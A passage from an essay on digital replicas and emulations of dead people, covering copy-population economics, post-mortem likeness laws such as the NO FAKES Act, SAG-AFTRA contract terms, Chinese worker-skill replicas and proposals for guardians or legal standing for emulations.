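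Total income is $1 billion in both of Finney's worlds. Suppose it stays fixed and one of the 1,000 rich copies makes another. The new copy earns about $999,000, and each existing copy loses about $999. The copy who made the decision bears only a thousandth of the total loss, so making another seems worthwhile to her. The others can reason the same way, and they can all keep making copies long after each has lost most of her original income.

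Hanson's comparison with parents doesn't answer this. Parents live in the same poorer household as the children they choose to have, but the lawyer in his example can stay comfortable while her copies start with nothing. Families of copies could avoid Finney's trap by limiting their numbers, but only if rival families did the same.

Finney's two worlds also raise an old dispute in population ethics. On the *total theory*, the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, so a huge number of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*. Most philosophers still find it repugnant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but some disagree, and some argue that almost every credible theory leads to a version of it.

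The value of a copy's life depends heavily on the income at which it stops being worth living. Suppose that value is log₁₀(income ÷ m), where m is the yearly income at which the life is just neutral. Each tenfold rise in income then adds one unit.

| Neutral income (m) | Total for 1,000 copies on $1 million | Total for 1 million copies on $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 3,301 | 301,030 |
| $990 | 3,004 | 4,365 |
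| $1,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| $1,100 | 2,959 | −41,393 |

The million poor copies are by far the better outcome if $500 is enough for a neutral life, but a disaster if it takes $1,100. Competition pushes wages toward the lowest income that copies will accept, and a small mistake about their quality of life matters most at that level.

Even a supporter of the total theory should share some of Finney's worry. If $1 billion is divided equally among the copies and the neutral income is $500, total welfare is highest with about 736,000 copies earning $1,359 each. But Hanson's lawyer would keep agreeing to copies until each earned only $500. There would then be two million copies, and by this formula their total welfare would be zero. The result would be less bleak if the extra copies increased total income, as Hanson expects.

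The total theory doesn't justify low pay either. By the same formula, an extra dollar does a thousand times more good for a copy on $1,000 than for an owner on $1 million. Finney asked what would happen if uploads' welfare counted equally in politics and they shared in any redistribution of wealth. He suspected that the riches Hanson promised to everyone else came from the copies.

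## Who could speak for the reconstructed dead

An emulated surgeon could complain that $2 an hour was a disgrace, but she would have difficulty finding a court, a union or an official with a duty to listen. A replica has no complaint of its own, but the dead person it imitates may have had strong views about being imitated, and someone living has to press them. Dead film stars already have several living advocates. Other reconstructed people would have few, if any, and most of the possible advocates have interests of their own.

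### Heirs and estates

In May 2025 Disney and Epic Games put a Darth Vader into the video game *Fortnite* who answered players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before. His family had agreed to this, according to Libnanews' *Répliques numériques à Hollywood*. Estates like his have the strongest legal position of anyone who might speak for the dead, because in several places they own the right to give or refuse consent.

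In the United States that right comes mostly from state law. A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would add a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice and visual likeness. Mondaq's *Trademark Law Alert* says the bill covers everyone, famous or not, living or dead. According to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026), people could license the right while alive but couldn't sign it away, and it could pass to someone else after they died. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*. The last action BillTrack50 lists is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar six days later.

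| Law | Whom it covers | Who can consent after death | How long after death | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code, section 3344.1 | People whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died | Whoever the person left the right to, otherwise close family | 70 years | Digital replica rules in force since January 2025 |
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 50-f | Performers, and others with a commercially valuable identity, who lived in New York when they died | Whoever the person left the right to, otherwise heirs | 40 years | In force since May 2021, amended in December 2025 |
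| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Everyone | Executors or heirs | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use | In force since July 2024 |
| NO FAKES Act | Everyone | Whoever inherits or acquires the right | 10 years, renewable in five-year steps up to 70 | Reached the Senate calendar on 24 June 2026 |
| Danish copyright proposal | Everyone | Presumably heirs | 50 years | Proposed in 2025, with a planned start of 31 March 2026 |

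The federal bill's renewal rule would give heirs a reason to license. To renew, they would have to show recent authorized public use, according to PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*. Suppose a structural engineer told her son that she never wanted a replica, and he turns down every offer for ten years. He would have no authorized use to show and might lose the power to enforce her wish. If he had licensed her voice to a chatbot company instead, he could renew up to twelve times. A famous actress's son would be in a better position because her old films might count as use. Tennessee's law creates much the same incentive after the first ten years.

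Heirs can also have reasons to oppose an emulation. The surgeon's children may love her, but they have inherited her house. If a court decided that the emulation was their mother, the emulation might ask for the house back, so the children could end up arguing in court that the emulation was someone else.

The surgeon's children might even control her emulation's voice. The federal bill applies to a realistic computer-generated voice that listeners can readily identify as a particular person's, when that person "did not actually perform". If the emulation speaks at a conference, whether the bill applies depends on whether she is the woman who died. If she isn't, she might need the dead woman's children's permission to use the only voice she has ever had. Nobody drafted the bill with emulations in mind, and a court might well refuse to read it this way.

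Article 49 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives see, correct or delete a dead person's data in the relatives' own lawful interests, unless the person arranged otherwise before dying.

### Whom the laws leave out

The California and New York laws don't cover most people, because their faces and voices have no commercial value. Tennessee's law and the federal bill cover ordinary people, but the federal bill protects only voice and visual likeness, and most work replicas need neither. A replica that reviews code as a dead programmer did, in plain text and under no name, would probably fall outside all five measures in the table. COLLEAGUE.SKILL produces this kind of replica when a user runs only the work half.

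The federal bill would apply if the company of the call-center worker with 500 hours of recorded speech cloned his voice, but it would give his family nothing if the company trained one model on everybody's calls and gave it a voice that nobody could identify. The Danish proposal covers imitations that someone makes available to the public, so it might not cover a replica that only a firm's own staff could use.

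Time limits exclude many others. A mathematician who died in 1950 would have passed even California's 70-year limit in 2020, and New York's law covers nobody who died before 29 May 2021. A decent argument for time limits is that historians and filmmakers need some freedom to portray the past. But the limits also give companies a reason to choose people who died long ago, because those people's heirs can't refuse.

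Divon told 404 Media that the law usually treats digital remains either as property to inherit or as a matter of privacy. He thinks neither approach works well for material that AI has turned into something interactive that earns money. Both approaches also fail to protect a dead person's working methods, which are usually what an employer wants.

### The actors' union

SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, won its first detailed terms on digital replicas after its 2023 strike. To use a dead performer's replica, a film or television producer who has signed the union's contract must get consent from the estate, whoever else controls the likeness, or the union, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*. Consent the performer gave while alive doesn't end at death. The producer must give a reasonably specific description of the use and can't get blanket permission for future projects.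 If the replica was made without the performer's participation, the producer doesn't need consent for uses that the First Amendment protects, such as satire, docudramas and biographies.

The union's power to consent is unusual because it gives a dead worker a representative who isn't a relative or a buyer. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* says this power applies when a producer claims it can't find the performer's representative. The union promises to first check that the producer has tried every reasonable way to find one. It also expected to set up a system for members to leave instructions on how it should respond to such requests.

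SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that members ratified a new contract on 4 June 2026, which runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The union's president said the contract builds on the gains of 2023. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists no change to the rule on dead performers, so that rule presumably still applies.

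Several of the new terms affect replicas of the dead:

- A producer who uses a replica that it didn't make itself must pay at least the rate for a day performer, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live actor would have earned them. Before, the contract set no minimum.
- A producer that transfers a replica to another company stays responsible for the contract's protections, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and that owner accepts the same duties in writing.
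- Only people with a legitimate business need may have access to replicas.
- A producer who wants to use a "synthetic", an AI character that resembles no identifiable performer, must show that it adds significant value compared with a digital replica as well as with a live actor.

The minimum payment protects the estate, but it probably matters more to living actors, because it removes much of the saving from casting someone who has died. The rule on synthetics gives producers a reason to choose a replica of a real person, including some who have died, over an invented performer.

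The new strike rule may leave a gap for dead performers. During a strike, producers may not use a performer's replica where that use needs consent and the performer "could refuse to render services". Because a dead performer can't refuse to work, a studio could argue from the summary's wording that it may keep using a dead star's replica, with the estate's permission, while living actors are on strike. The full contract may rule this out, and the union would certainly fight it.

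SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) tells members that the producer legally owns any replica made in connection with their work on a film, and that consent and payment are conditions on how the producer may use it. The union has accepted this ownership and bargained over use. That arrangement is sensible for a replica, but for a conscious worker it would be slavery, even if the pay were good.

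A union that represents living people would also have trouble representing emulations. If the 200 living surgeons in a hospital union admitted 1,000 copies of one dead surgeon, the copies could outvote them on everything, so the living members would have a strong reason to keep the copies out. If the union instead demanded that each copy cost the hospital as much as a living surgeon, it would protect its members' jobs, but the hospital might then have no reason to run the copies. A copy entitled to $50 an hour could be left without a job, and she might need that job to keep running.

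### Workers who compete with the dead

The union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organize. According to Libnanews, the union complained that Llama Productions had used the AI voice in place of living actors who could have played Darth Vader, without notifying it or bargaining over the change. The union didn't challenge the Jones family's right to license his voice. A charge of this kind starts a dispute but doesn't show that the company broke the law.

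The family and the union both had a say over the replica, and neither needed to claim to speak for Jones. The actors' grievance would have been just as strong if Jones had left written instructions to use his voice in video games.

Living workers who compete with replicas can still help the dead by accident. If employers must give notice, bargain and pay human rates before they use a replica, they will make fewer replicas without permission. These workers also have a permanent reason to keep watch, while an heir may lose interest after a few years.

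Help from living workers would be most dangerous to an emulation. A replica loses nothing when actors get it withdrawn, but surgeons who got an emulation withdrawn would put a person out of work and possibly end that person's existence. Banning new copies would serve living surgeons and also spare future copies from bad conditions. Switching off existing copies would serve the surgeons just as well, so there is no reason to trust them to choose between the two.

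### Former employees who can still object

The closest precedent for ordinary workers comes from the 2026 disputes over replicas of people who have left their jobs. In *When workers become ‘skills’*, an essay in Internet Policy Review, Qian and Yu (2026) identify three gaps in the rules and describe a case in which the person couldn't object. Shortly after the death of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese university admissions consultant, someone published a package called "Zhang Xuefeng.skill" on GitHub. Its creator said he had built it from Zhang's books, interviews and public materials, and that it answered questions in Zhang's voice.

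The first problem is who owns an employee's judgment. An employee sells her labor, but Qian and Yu argue that she doesn't also sell the judgment she has developed through practice. Often no one can say how much of that judgment came from company training and how much from her own life. Data protection law covers the records and intellectual property law covers works she wrote, but an engineer's habit of distrusting a certain type of joint isn't clearly a record or a work.

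Chinese legal experts interviewed by Hou agree that current rules weren't written for this. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, separates work data, which a company may own, from the broader abilities a person builds up over years. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University wants employers and employees to settle ownership by contract until the law is updated. That would suit employees whose rare skills let them negotiate, but most people sign the contract they are offered.

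In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose recordings had been used in a text-to-speech product. One of the companies held the copyright in the recordings, but the court found that this didn't include permission to make an AI version of her voice. If courts applied the same reasoning to work files, an employer could own every email an engineer sent and still need the engineer's permission to build a replica from them. But it's much easier to identify someone by their voice than by how they judge bridges, so the ruling may not extend to work files.

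The second gap concerns use and benefit. A company can keep running a replica after the employee leaves, and Qian and Yu say that she often has no right to refuse and no share of what the replica earns. Zhang Linghan suggests that future law may need "digital sharing", which would give workers part of the profit. If a replica saved a company $40,000 a year and the law gave the former employee a tenth, she would get $4,000 a year while alive, and her heirs could receive it afterwards. The hard part would be proving that the saving came from her records and not from the base model, which may account for most of it.

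The third is responsibility. People tend to treat a replica's answers as what the person would have said, but that person usually can't correct them. When an answer causes harm, the developer, the company and the user can each blame the others.

Living workers can defend themselves without relying on any of this law. Deng Xiaoxian, a product manager with a law degree, built the anti-distillation tool because she objected to companies keeping people at work "forever without compensation". When China Daily gave the tool advice to open a feature article with a character in a specific scene, it returned a vaguer version, saying that an opening can take different forms depending on the effect the writer wants. Such changes are hard to detect because corporate documents are often just as vague.

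Employees can also complain to a journalist, sue, or refuse to hand over their files. Zhang Xuefeng had died before the package appeared, so he could do none of this. Rules that today's employees win might also protect them after death, but only if those rules explicitly cover the dead, and a right to object does little for a dead person unless somebody else can exercise it.

### Regulators

A regulator can investigate without waiting for a complaint. This would help an emulated surgeon, because the hospital could reset her and erase any complaint she made. Only someone with access to the hospital's computer logs could discover that she had complained. A law that required employers to record every pause, reset and deletion, and let inspectors read the records, would protect her better than a complaints hotline.

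No regulator now has the job of speaking for the reconstructed dead, and existing regulators' powers mostly concern other people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to dead people's data, though member states can add their own rules. Labor agencies act for employees, so an emulation would first have to persuade them that she was an employee.

A Chinese draft rule on digital humans comes somewhat closer. Qian and Yu say it assigns separate responsibilities to technology providers, service providers, users and distribution platforms. Users would share duties such as disclosing identity, reviewing content and responding to risks. This could help settle who is liable when a replica gives bad advice, but the roles they list don't include a representative of the person the replica imitates.

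Governments would also have money at stake. At a tax of $3 per hour worked, a million copies working 2,000 hours a year would bring in $6 billion. Part of that could pay for very good inspectors, but a finance ministry that had come to rely on the revenue would be reluctant to hear that the copies wanted to stop.

### Guardians and legal standing

A person could choose a representative before she died, as people already choose someone to make medical decisions for them. Divon asks whether people will get something like a "digital DNR", modeled on hospitals' do-not-resuscitate orders. SAG-AFTRA's plan to collect instructions from its members is a small version of the same idea. A chosen representative could refuse a replica, insist on limits and sue a company that broke them. The main objection is that the representative would speak for the person who died. An emulation who wanted something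 different would need a representative who took instructions from her instead. The arrangement also does nothing for people who die without choosing a representative, and that will be nearly everyone.

Courts could appoint a guardian instead. They already appoint them for children and for adults who can't manage their own affairs, but the ward has to be someone the law recognizes as a person. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed guardians for forests and rivers too. Anyone who thought a river was in danger could ask a court to appoint a guardian, who could inspect the river and sue on its behalf. New Zealand adopted a similar arrangement for the Whanganui River in 2017, with one guardian nominated by the government and another by the river's Māori tribes.

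The usual objection to Stone is that a guardian has to guess what a river wants. An emulated surgeon could tell her guardian what she wants, so the more serious objection in her case is practical. If a hospital starts 1,000 fresh copies every morning and ends them after an eight-hour shift, it creates 365,000 wards a year, and no court could hear from any of them before she was ended. A single guardian for all the copies of one template could handle that number, and could negotiate with the hospital before it made any. But that guardian might accept terms that suit 990 copies and are unbearable for the other ten.

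Legislatures may also block the idea in advance. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting legal personhood to AI, animals, plants and bodies of water. An employer could argue that the ban covers a scanned surgeon because she is AI. If she were allowed a lawyer, the lawyer could answer that she is a human mind running on unusual hardware.

Another proposal would let digital minds act for themselves. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, mainly to give these systems a reason to cooperate with humans. The same rights would let an emulated surgeon keep her wages, rent her own computer and sue the hospital.

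The main objection is that these rights only help someone who can reach a court, and the hospital could pause or reset her before she got there. She would need an outsider with the power to check on her, and a place to run that the hospital didn't control. Even then, a company could make a thousand compliant copies and have them all testify that conditions were excellent.
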